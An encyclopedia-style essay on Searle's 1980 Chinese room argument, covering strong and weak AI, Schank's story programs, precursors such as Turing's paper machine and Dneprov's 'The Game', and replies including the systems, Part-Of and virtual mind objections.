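# Searle's Chinese room and the question whether syntax suffices for understanding

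## What strong AI claims and what Searle was answering

The Chinese room is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that a computer can understand a language, and so have a mind, just by running the right program. John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at Berkeley, published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, with comments from 27 researchers and his replies. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a program by hand, producing good written Chinese without understanding any of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts it among the best-known arguments in recent philosophy. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that well over 100 articles on it had appeared by the mid-1990s, and by then the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting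 Searle.

### Strong and weak AI

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, separates two views of how computers relate to the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. A psychologist with a theory of how people remember lists of words can write the theory as a program and check whether the program makes the mistakes that people make. The psychologist does not have to suppose that the program remembers anything. Searle does not object to weak AI.

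Strong AI goes further and holds that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", which understands and has other mental states in the same sense that a person does. Searle identifies two claims in this view. The first is that the programmed computer literally understands, and the second is that the program explains how human beings understand. The first could be true without the second, since a program might conceivably understand stories in a way quite unlike the human one, and Searle argues against each separately.

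Strong AI claims that computers literally understand. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle regarded this as harmless metaphor, since we build tools for our purposes and describe them in terms of those purposes. He thought there would be nothing to discuss if strong AI credited computers with understanding only in this sense. He preferred the bolder claim he found in a 1963 paper by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, that the cognition they attributed to computers was exactly the same as the human kind. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood English fully, French less well, German less well again and Chinese not at all. But he claimed that the computer, like his car, had zero understanding.

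Strong AI in this sense is a claim about programs, and one can deny it without denying that machines can think. Searle held that brains are machines and that they think, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough by itself for thinking.

### Syntax, semantics and intentionality

Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules that act on those shapes. Someone who reads no English can still follow the instruction "wherever you find the mark *hamburger*, copy out the mark next to it on this list", because it only requires comparing shapes. Searle calls this kind of work "formal" because the person identifies the symbols entirely by how they look.

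Semantics concerns what symbols mean or refer to. The word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and a person could not learn this from the letters alone.

Intentionality is a philosopher's term for being about something, and it has no special connection with intending to do things. A desire for chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought can be about Manhattan, or about Harry Potter, who does not exist. Understanding a sentence about a restaurant seems to involve having thoughts about restaurants, which is why Searle could state his main thesis as the claim that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.

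### Why a machine might have a mind

Strong AI is easier to understand in light of functionalism, the theory of mind behind it. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The material that fills the role is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares mental states to doorstops. A brick, a wedge of rubber or a heavy book can each be a doorstop, because anything that holds a door open is one. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state tends to result from bodily damage and in turn produces wincing, distress and efforts to make it stop.

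Part of the theory's appeal is that it does not tie minds to human biology. If extraterrestrials had some other organ in place of a brain, and it played the same causal role, it would seem arbitrary to insist that they felt no pain. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different materials can fill the same role.

Computationalism is the form of functionalism that says what makes a state a belief or a pain is its computational role, the part it plays in processing information. A program specifies a set of computational roles, and any machine that runs the program has states that fill them. So if understanding a story consists in filling certain computational roles, a machine running the right program understands the story. Someone who accepts computationalism and thinks that the right program could exist therefore has little room to reject strong AI. If Searle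 is right that running a program is not enough for understanding, computationalism fails along with strong AI.

Critics have pointed out that if having a mind depends only on a system's pattern of activity, some very unusual systems would have minds too. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China passing signals by telephone in the pattern of a brain's neurons, and in 1989, nine years after Searle's article, Tim Maudlin discussed a computer built from buckets of water.

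### The Turing test

Functionalism is a theory of what a mental state is, but it doesn't say how to tell from outside whether a machine has one. For that, many people looked to a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden party and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing’s 1948 ‘Paper Chess Machine’ Test*, pieces the rules together from Turing's papers and broadcasts. The messages are typed so that the machine's voice and appearance don't affect the verdict. The judges should not be experts on machines, and the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of them. The judges should sometimes face a real person, since otherwise they could answer "machine" every time without thinking.

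Questions may be on any subject. The sample questions in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the respondent declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry), a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing said elsewhere that the machine may use such tricks, including delays and mistakes, to seem more like a person.

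The Turing test measures whether a machine's typed answers can pass for a human's, not how the machine produces them. Łupkowski treats a pass as good evidence that the machine thinks, because thinking would best explain its performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia states Turing's proposal more strongly, as a rule that if a machine passes, we should count it as intelligent. Searle objects to the proposal on either reading because he thinks two systems could both pass when only one of them understands.

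### Schank's story programs

Searle chose to answer researchers at Yale. Roger Schank, who worked on getting computers to process ordinary language, and the psychologist Robert Abelson had developed a theory of how people follow stories that leave most things out. Their central idea was the script, which Bower (1979) explains as the memory structure that holds a person's general knowledge of a routine situation, such as visiting a dentist or riding a bus. The restaurant script has roles (customer, waiter), props and a usual order of events, in which the customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

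According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the program behind Searle's example was the Yale group's SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* reports SAM's answers to questions about an eight-sentence story. John goes to a restaurant, a hostess seats him and gives him a menu, a waiter comes, John orders lobster, the service is quick, John leaves a large tip, and he goes. No sentence mentions eating or paying. SAM printed "Lobster" when asked what John ate, "John" when asked who paid the bill, and "Probably" when asked whether John enjoyed the lobster.

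SAM matched each sentence to an event in the restaurant script and linked the events into a causal chain, in which each state makes the next action possible and each action produces the next state. The script supplied any steps the story skipped. When asked what happened when the hostess brought the menu, SAM returned the part of the chain from that event to the next one in the story: John read the menu, and the waiter saw him and went over to the table. It answered "why" questions using a stored ordering of goals, in which John went to the restaurant to eat and paid in order to leave.

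Some of the answers sound surprisingly natural. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM printed that no, the hostess did. A bare "no" would have been correct, but SAM had a rule that treated the part of a question the script leaves open as the interesting part. The script specifies that a customer gets a menu, but not who brings it. SAM could also print its paraphrase of the lobster story in both Chinese and English.

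Searle gives a similar example with two stories about a man who orders a hamburger. In the first, it arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. In the second, he is very pleased with it and leaves a large tip. Both stories leave out whether he ate the hamburger. When asked, people answer "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, and a program like Schank's gives the same answers.

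Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, wrote that SAM was "capable of using scripts to understand". Lehnert ties understanding the relation between two events, at least in part, to being able to construct a causal chain between them. Someone who hears that John had a bad car accident is not surprised that Mary no longer wants to ride with him, because the accident led to her reluctance. In this fairly definite sense, a program understands a story when it has built the chain and can use it to fill the gaps. *Plans*, a chapter of Schank and Abelson's 1977 book, says that if every story were made of scripts, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge. They also conceded that nobody could store a script for every story, and that less familiar situations call for more general planning.

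Whether this amounts to strong AI is less clear than Searle suggests. The word "literally" is his, and one could grant that SAM builds causal chains and still wonder whether anything in it understands what a lobster is. The Yale work gives him more support on the claim about human beings. Lehnert rejects a rival method, theorem proving, partly because people do not work that way, and she praises computer models for making researchers account for memory processes that people really have. However, a supporter of weak AI could agree with both points.

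SAM's narrowness does not matter to Searle's argument. He says it does not depend on the details of Schank's programs and would also apply to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, other well-known language programs of the period, and to any other computer simulation of the mind. He is willing to suppose that the program answers as well as a native speaker.

### Looking inside the machine

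Searle tested strong AI by asking what it would be like to be the thing that runs the program. Others, including Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716), had tried something similar. In section 17 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor finds parts pushing other parts but nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to any machine. He meant this as an argument against materialism as a whole.

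That makes the mill a problem for anyone who thinks that brains produce thought. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see, as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, squirts of neurotransmitters at best, and nothing to explain the experience of understanding a language. Either brains do not think, or the visitor's failure to find an explanation proves little. Searle was sure that brains think, so he needed an argument that would count against programs but not against brains.

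Turing supplied the device for Searle's argument, though he wanted it for the opposite purpose. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he pointed out that a man with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows written rules can in effect do whatever a general-purpose computer can do, only slowly. He called the combination of man and rules a "paper machine". During the war he had written instructions of this sort for human "computers" working on German ciphers, who did not need to know what their calculations were for.

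Turing's example was chess. Two rather poor players, A and C, sit in separate rooms, and an operator, B, works a paper machine that plays "a not very bad game". C plays against either A or the paper machine, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing added that he had done an experiment of roughly this kind, and Łupkowski considers it the prototype of Turing's later test. Turing advised choosing an operator who was both a mathematician and a chess player, but only for speed. Following the rules requires no knowledge of chess. A string such as "N–QB7" may mean nothing to the operator, who need not know that he is taking part in a game.

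The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov (the pen name of the physicist Anatoly Mickevich) used the same device to argue against thinking machines in his 1961 short story "The Game". The English text appears in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018). Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in blocks across a Moscow stadium. For about four hours, without knowing why, they take binary numbers from a neighbour, do a small sum or drop some digits, and pass the result on. The next day Zarubin asks who speaks Portuguese, and no one does. He then tells them that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian by acting out the parts of a Soviet computer, the Ural. The last word came out as gibberish because one bored student had left early.

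Zarubin concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. He argues that if people, who can think, had no idea what they were doing, it is hopeless to look for thoughts in radio tubes and semiconductors. One delegate, Golovin, objects that no single neuron has thoughts either and that a thought is the joint product of many. Zarubin asks whether, in that case, the air over the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants could conceive of, and Golovin sits down. Zarubin's reply ridicules the point about neurons but does not answer it.

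*John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor, a Short Story "The Game"* (2021) pairs the two because both ask whether computers can think and both answer no. That answer fits Zarubin better than Searle. Zarubin calls thinking a higher form of motion of living matter, which would rule out any lifeless machine, whereas Searle allows that an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers could think. Searle's scenario is also more forceful, because he gives the whole program to one man. Each of Dneprov's mathematicians handles a tiny fraction of the work, so it is no great surprise that none of them picks up any Portuguese.

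## The Chinese room and the conclusion drawn from it

Searle tests the theory that understanding a story consists in running a program like Schank's by imagining that he runs such a program himself.

### The man and the three batches

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside then give him a second batch of Chinese writing, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. He understands the rules, which identify every symbol by its shape alone. Finally, he gets a third batch and more English instructions that tell him how to match it with the first two and which Chinese symbols to hand back.

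Unknown to the man, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules in English "the program". The first batch therefore stands in for the knowledge of restaurants that Schank's group stored in their computer, and the man stands in for the computer.

Searle does not write out any of the rules, but a simple example shows how they might work. Suppose the people outside send in the story about the burned hamburger and then ask whether the man ate it. In the question, the operator finds a mark that he thinks of as "the ladder". Following the rules, he finds the ladder in the first batch and notes the mark after it, which he thinks of as "the fishhook". He then looks for the fishhook in the second batch. If a mark like a crossed box stands in front of it, he must copy out one string of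 symbols from a list, and if not, a different one. He finds the crossed box, so he copies out the first string and passes it to the people outside.

To a Chinese reader this is a sensible exchange. The ladder means eating, and the fishhook means paying, which comes after eating in the restaurant script. The crossed box means "not". The customer in the story left without paying, and the operator's answer reads "No, he did not eat it." In the other story the customer was pleased with his hamburger and paid the bill, and the same rules produce "Yes, he ate it." A real program would need much better rules, since people sometimes eat a meal and then refuse to pay for it. But better rules would only give the operator more matching and copying to do, and he still would not know that any of it was about food.

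Searle then imagines that the people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. But he produces the two sets of answers differently. He answers the hamburger question in English by thinking about an angry customer and a ruined meal, whereas in Chinese he only looks for the symbols his rules specify.

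The English questions are easy to overlook, and a short summary that Searle gave in 1999, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, leaves them out. They give the argument a standard of comparison. The same man answers both sets of questions equally well, so a general inability to follow stories can't explain why he doesn't understand the Chinese. Searle also doesn't have to define understanding, because the argument only requires that the man has it in English and lacks it in Chinese.

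### What follows for strong AI

Searle rejects strong AI's first claim, that the programmed computer understands the stories. He says it is quite obvious that he does not understand a word of the Chinese stories, although he has the program and gives the right answers. He concludes that Schank's computer does not understand them either, since it has nothing he lacks.

A computer has some things that Searle in the room lacks, such as speed and a great many transistors, but these belong to the machine and not to the program. A supporter of strong AI who said that the computer understands because of its transistors would be conceding that the program is not enough, which is all that Searle wants to prove.

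Searle is more cautious about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. The operator runs the program without understanding, so the program cannot be the whole explanation, but Searle accepts the empirical possibility that it is part of it. He says that his example suggests, but does not demonstrate, that programs are irrelevant to how he understands English, and that nobody has given the slightest reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he replied in 1980 that there is considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols, and that Searle offers no alternative explanation. The Chinese room does not settle this dispute, because a process can contribute to understanding without being enough for it.

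### The argument as a reductio

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the case against the first claim as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to something false. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
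3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Strong AI holds that the program produces the understanding, so it should not matter what runs the program. This is why the first premise covers any system that runs it. Searle said in 2010 that "same implemented program" defines a class of systems without specifying what they are made of. A man following rules belongs to this class as much as a computer does, and if he fails to understand, the claim about the whole class is false. If strong AI claimed instead that only some systems running the program understand, something besides the program would have to account for the difference.

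The thought experiment supports the second premise, which claims both that the man could run the program and that running it would not give him an understanding of Chinese. The evidence that he would not understand is Searle's report of how things would seem to him, along with the contrast with English. The word "thereby" excludes irrelevant cases, such as one in which the man comes to understand the stories because he takes Chinese lessons in the evenings, not because he runs the program.

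The first premise is imprecise because it attributes understanding to "the system" without saying what the system is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same imprecision in a 1978 article by Schank, whose title credits the computer with understanding while the text credits the program, SAM. If the thing that understands is neither the man nor a part of him, his failure to understand Chinese proves much less, and the systems reply starts from this point.

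According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the room is a counterexample to both behaviourism and functionalism. Behaviourists hold that acting intelligently is all there is to being intelligent, and the operator's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Functionalists also require the right inner procedures, but the operator can follow whatever procedures they write down. If he still understands nothing, both theories are wrong. Searle claims that no procedure of this kind is enough for understanding, because a person could follow it without understanding anything. He insists that this is a stronger claim than saying two machines can give the same answers by different methods. A functionalist would accept the weaker claim and ask for a better method.

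### What kind of possibility the argument needs

No program in 1980 could converse fluently in Chinese, so the first premise is naturally read as a claim about a program that could exist. The second premise is about what a man could do with that program. On this reading, the argument belongs to modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Damper (2006), in *The logic of Searle's Chinese room argument*, reconstructs it as a modal reductio in five steps.

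Much then depends on what "could" means. In practice a man would probably not live long enough to finish a decent conversation, but Searle's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he replied to his critics in 1980 that intentionality could not consist in running a program, because an agent could run the program and lack the right kind of intentionality.

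In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) argues that this possibility does not establish Searle's conclusion. He lays the argument out in nine steps, the first six of which retell the story, from the man's ignorance of Chinese to his flawless answers. The seventh is that if all of this is possible together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. The eighth is that it is possible, and the ninth is the conclusion. Shaffer grants the story but rejects the seventh step, because the story shows at most that the man in the room lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states. To reach a conclusion about syntax in general, Searle needs the further premise that if this man lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

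Shaffer thinks this further premise is false and offers a counterexample. He imagines a world just like ours except for one additional law of nature, by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. He compares this with liquidity, an emergent property in the actual world. In the imagined world, a man whose rules were too simple would not understand Chinese, but he would if his rules were rich enough. His failure with the simple rules therefore would not show that syntax is never enough.

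Searle has an answer to this, since he says that he can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. If he is right, richer rules will not help, and Shaffer's law does not hold in our world, whatever may be true in others. But this is a much larger claim than the one the hamburger exchange makes obvious. It covers every possible program, including programs far more complicated than anything Schank wrote, and Searle asks us to be equally certain about all of them. Shaffer has shown that someone who is unsure about the very rich programs can accept everything in the story and still reject the conclusion, though he has not shown that any program produces understanding.

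### The five propositions

The abstract of the 1980 article places the room within a longer argument. Searle numbers five propositions, which come to this:

1. Certain processes in the brain are sufficient for intentionality.
2. Running a computer program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. The brain therefore does not produce intentionality by running a program.
4. Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
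5. Nobody could therefore create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers.

Only the first two claims need support from outside the list. Searle assumes the first as an empirical fact about how minds depend on brains. He says the main purpose of his article is to establish the second, and the Chinese room is his argument for it.

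The third proposition follows from the first two. If the brain produced intentionality by running a program, then running that program would be enough to produce it, but according to the second proposition, no program is enough. The fourth depends only on the first. Searle calls it trivial, which it is if "equal" just means able to produce the same effect. If "equal" means having a similar chemistry, the first proposition does not support the fourth, because we cannot infer from what brains can do what else can do it. The fifth combines the second and fourth.

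A critic who rejects the second proposition therefore also undermines the third and fifth, but not the first and fourth. Most of Searle's opponents accept that brains produce minds but object to his claims about programs.

### What Searle grants

Searle holds that machines can think, and he ends his article with a series of questions meant to prevent the common misreading that the Chinese room shows they cannot. He counts brains as machines, so some machines already think. A machine built by people could think too, if they could give it a nervous system sufficiently like ours, since duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. Other chemical principles might also work, and Martians might have minds although their brains were made of different stuff. Searle regards this as an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

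Searle even says yes when he asks whether a digital computer could think. If a digital computer is anything we can correctly describe as running a program, then people are digital computers, and people think. He says no only to the last question, whether something could think or understand *solely* because it was running the right program.

One common response to Searle's argument, which he calls the many mansions reply, was that AI need not be limited to digital computers, and that researchers would eventually build devices with whatever processes a mind requires. His only objection is that this redefines AI as anything that artificially produces cognition. He set out to refute the more precise thesis that mental processes are computations over symbols identified by their form.

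Searle predicts no limit on what computers will be able to do, so a program that conversed like a native speaker would not count against his argument. He adds in a note that he is not saying Schank is committed to the claims of strong AI.

Some critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and that in some cases there may be no fact about whether someone understands, only a decision about how to use the word. Searle replies "of course, of course", but says this doesn't affect his argument. He needs only clear cases of understanding, such as his understanding of English, and clear cases where it is absent, such as his with Chinese. In a note he adds that understanding normally requires mental states that are true or successful, but that he is concerned only with whether someone has the states.

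Searle's examples answer the complaint that "understanding" is vague, since a vague word can still have clear cases. But they do not show that a computer which answers questions about stories clearly lacks understanding. Everyone agrees that Searle's car understands nothing, while people who thought that SAM had some low degree of understanding would not agree to class it with the car. Searle needs the thought experiment to persuade them.

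### Whether a man could run any program

The second premise of the reductio requires a man who really runs the program. Critics usually grant this, but Fodor did not. In his 1980 reply, he had agreed that running the same program as a brain is not by itself sufficient for having that brain's beliefs. He changed his mind in "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room", published in a 1991 collection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he now said that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step. In an electronic computer, one state of the circuits directly causes the next, whereas in the room a symbol causes a man to look at it, consult a rule and decide to obey the rule. Fodor concluded that the man does not instantiate the same machine as a Chinese speaker's brain, and that his failure to understand is therefore irrelevant.

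Searle called Fodor's objection perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms he had received. He took Fodor to be claiming that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to do so, and he thought Fodor had given no argument for such an extraordinary claim.

Searle has the stronger argument in this exchange. We normally say that a clerk who works through a long division carries out the procedure, even though he reads the numbers and could stop whenever he liked. Fodor can use a stricter definition, and there is a real causal difference between the clerk and a circuit, but he needs a reason to think that this difference matters to understanding. A functionalist will find it hard to give one, because functionalism holds that it does not matter what fills a causal role as long as something does.

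The other objection is that a man in a room may not be able to run every program. Searle's confidence that he could is based on the Church–Turing thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. Roughly, the thesis is that whatever a clerk could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, a Turing machine, which is a very simple idealised computer, could calculate too. The converse, that a clerk could calculate whatever a Turing machine could, is not in doubt, as Turing's paper machine illustrates. Together, these claims can seem to imply that a man in a room could run any program.

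Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, argues that the thesis does not justify this inference and that the inference's conclusion is false. The thesis is about which results a method can reach, and two machines may reach the same result by different steps. For example, a program might require two operations to happen at the same time. A man working alone would have to do them one after the other. He might get the same answer every time, but arguably he would be running a different program. If understanding depends on the program and not just on the answers, this difference could determine whether there is any understanding. Sprevak concludes that one can accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program, because the room may be unable to run that program.

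In a 2002 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, Jack Copeland denies that connectionism, which models the mind as a network of many simple units, implies that a roomful of people could simulate a brain. The Church–Turing thesis is about what a clerk can do by rote, and it does not imply that a clerk could do everything a brain does. If brains rely on processes that no clerk could work through step by step, then the operator in Searle's room could not imitate them, and we could learn nothing about them from his ignorance of Chinese.

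This possibility does little to support strong AI. Searle directed his argument at Turing machine simulations of the mind, and a clerk can carry out the steps of any Turing machine. Someone who thinks understanding depends on a process no clerk could carry out has already given up the idea that an ordinary digital computer could understand just by running a program.

Sprevak's objection is harder to set aside, because two programs can differ in their steps even when both run on ordinary computers. But it limits multiple realizability, which gave functionalism part of its appeal, because a program that a man with unlimited time and paper cannot run puts some demands on its hardware. Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls the objection atypical because Sprevak, unlike other critics of the argument, agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room at all.

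## Whether something other than the man understands

Unlike Sprevak, many of Searle's critics accept only that the man does not understand Chinese. They say he is one part of a larger arrangement, and that a program might produce understanding in something other than the person who carries it out.

### The systems reply

Searle calls this objection the systems reply. The man has a large ledger of rules, a supply of scratch paper and pencils, and "data banks" of Chinese symbols. Supporters of the reply say that the whole system of man, ledger, paper and symbols understands the stories. The man only does the job of a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions one at a time. Someone can think that a computer understands Chinese without thinking that its processor does.

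In the hamburger stories, for example, working out whether the customer ate requires knowing that people in a restaurant eat before they pay. The man never learns this fact. The first batch of symbols contains it as the order of two marks, and it affects the answer only because he follows a rule that takes him from one mark to the next. Neither the man nor the paper can use the fact alone, but together they do. Supporters of the reply say we should look for understanding in this combination.

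The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Ned Block as one of the first to press the systems reply, and lists Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Georges Rey among the many others. Rey said in 1986 that the person in the room is just the system's processor, which suggests looking for understanding in the whole system but doesn't establish that the system has any. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in 2002, writing that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese", and that Searle contradicts himself by describing a machine that speaks Chinese without understanding it. This follows only if good enough answers guarantee understanding, which Searle denies.

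The philosopher Margaret Boden objected in 1988 that Searle looks for understanding at the wrong level. She held that people, not brains, understand English and see bean sprouts, although they need brains to do so. She also pointed out that the man in the room, unlike a processor, is a conscious agent. By putting him in the processor's place, Searle gets readers to see the system from the position of one component, which makes it easy to miss the rest.

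### Memorizing the room

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The man would still not know which symbol refers to hamburgers. Searle infers that the system does not understand Chinese either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

Searle says he is embarrassed to give even this answer to the systems reply, because he finds it so implausible that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could combine with "bits of paper" to form something that does. But combining things often produces abilities that none of them has separately. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can with pencil and paper. Understanding may be different, but Searle's finding the idea implausible doesn't show that it is.

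The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the memorizing answer with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 example of Otto, a man with memory loss who keeps in a notebook the information that other people keep in their heads. If Otto can regain an ability by moving information into a notebook, Searle should be able to gain one by moving a notebook's contents into his head. So if the man, ledger and paper together understood Chinese, the man who has memorized everything should understand it too. This makes the memorizing answer look like a fair test of the systems reply, but it is fair only if the understanding would belong to the man who did the memorizing.

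Searle expected some opponents to object that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. He replies that they are "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows that the story is about a restaurant and what "hamburger" means, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle to write after which. The Chinese subsystem is also just a part of the English one, since the man operates it by following rules in English.

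Searle is describing what the man knows here, which is that one squiggle follows another. If the Chinese subsystem has knowledge of its own, we can't discover it by asking how the symbols look to the man. If it has none, as Searle believes, then it does not even know about the squiggles. So the comparison adds no evidence beyond the fact that the man cannot read Chinese.

Searle also asks why anyone should believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese. The only reason he can see is that the man gives the right answers by running a program, and so could pass the Turing test in Chinese. Whether that test is adequate is one of the points in dispute, so he says that the systems reply "begs the question". This objection is a good answer to Kurzweil.

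Searle's last objection is that the systems reply implies that absurd things have minds. We can describe a stomach as processing information, and under some descriptions it runs any number of programs. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then stomachs, hearts and livers understand too. One might object that stomachs take in food, not information. Searle replies that the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man either, and that an observer could treat food as information. He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". A science of the mind ought to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and Searle thinks it can't do this if nearly everything has a mind.

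A supporter of the systems reply can avoid most of this objection by being more selective about which systems understand. Strong AI is a claim about the *right* program, and a stomach, unlike the room, does not answer questions. Searle could still say that which program a stomach runs depends on how we choose to describe it, but that would be a problem for computationalism in general, not just for the systems reply.

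### From the man to his parts

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland examines Searle's inference, leaving aside whether the system understands. Searle infers that because no amount of symbol manipulation enables the man, whom Copeland calls Joe Soap, to understand Chinese, no amount of symbol manipulation by Joe enables the system to understand Chinese. Copeland says this is plainly invalid. One might as well infer that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea from the fact that its cleaner has never done so.

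The Stanford Encyclopedia counts Copeland as a supporter of the systems reply, but in this essay he deliberately avoids endorsing it. He agrees with Searle that simply asserting that the system understands begs the question. He even thinks Searle's conclusion is true of Schank's program SAM, but he objects that Searle's argument doesn't establish it.

Searle tries to close the gap by having the man memorize everything. The system is then part of the man, and the argument needs only one more premise, which Copeland calls the "Part-Of" principle: if a person cannot do something, then no part of that person can do it. This premise makes the argument valid, but Searle never defends it. As a counterexample, Copeland imagines AI researchers who imprint a program on a small area of a man's cortex, leaving all his faculties intact. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements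 about past and future. The researchers type in formulas and the results appear on a screen, but the man doesn't understand them. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't.

In a 2002 paper reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copeland says that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though very few cricketers could solve such an equation themselves.

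Searle could insist that the man in the cellar can prove theorems, since a part of him does. Copeland points out that this would weaken Searle's own argument. It would mean that the man's denial that he can prove theorems is no evidence that he can't, and Searle relies entirely on the operator's denial that he understands Chinese.

Searle might do better to say that understanding is a special case. A pocket calculator finds square roots without understanding anything, so a patch of cortex might prove theorems without understanding anything either. Copeland thinks this is an unpromising way to save the principle. He imagines researchers who induce the man's liver to emulate a brain, with its own channels for input and output, and says that the principle would then fail for every form of cognition. This assumes that a liver emulating a brain would think, which Searle would deny, but the example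 doesn't need emulation. If surgeons gave a man a second living brain, from a Chinese speaker, and kept it working inside his body, Searle would presumably agree that this part of the man understood Chinese, whatever the man himself said. Searle doesn't object to crediting parts of a person with understanding, since, as Copeland notes, he finds it natural to say that his brain understands English, just as his stomach digests pizza.

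The Part-Of principle is therefore also false for understanding. Searle may still be right that no part of the man who memorized the program understands Chinese, but to show this he needs a reason that concerns the program, not just the man's ignorance of Chinese.

### Two people in one head

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole (1984) and Block (1998) argued that if a part of the man did understand, his situation would resemble a case of multiple personality. In their view, the man who memorizes the rules does not become the system. There would be two people in his head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. The English speaker would be telling the truth only about himself when he says that he doesn't understand the Chinese answers.

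Cole supported this with a thought experiment in which each of his neurons is conscious. A neuron notices when neurotransmitters reach it and when it releases them to its neighbours. Cole thinks such neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced someone who understood English, particularly if they themselves thought only in Chinese. They would be wrong, since their activity produces Cole, who understands English and not Chinese. The operator in the room may be in the same position as one of these neurons.

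This is a good reason not to rely on the operator to tell us whether anything understands Chinese, but it is no reason to think that something does. We already know that a brain's activity can produce an English speaker, but we don't know in advance that the activity in the room can produce a Chinese speaker.

Searle's remark that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one shows only that a second person, who understood Chinese, would depend on the man. This Chinese speaker would exist only because the man followed rules in English, and would stop thinking whenever the man stopped following them. But a person also stops thinking soon after his heart stops, and we do not conclude that his thoughts belong to his heart.

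### The virtual mind reply

If there are two people in the man's head, "the system" may be the wrong name for the one who understands Chinese. Supporters of the virtual mind reply say it is. They hold that running a program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the system as a whole. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind when Searle's article first appeared in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

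The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares virtual minds to characters in a video game. A game may include a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console produces both characters but is neither of them. On this view, supporters of strong AI should say that the running computer *creates* understanding of Chinese, not that the computer understands Chinese. This claim is just as bold as the one Searle attacked, but it implies nothing about what the operator will understand.

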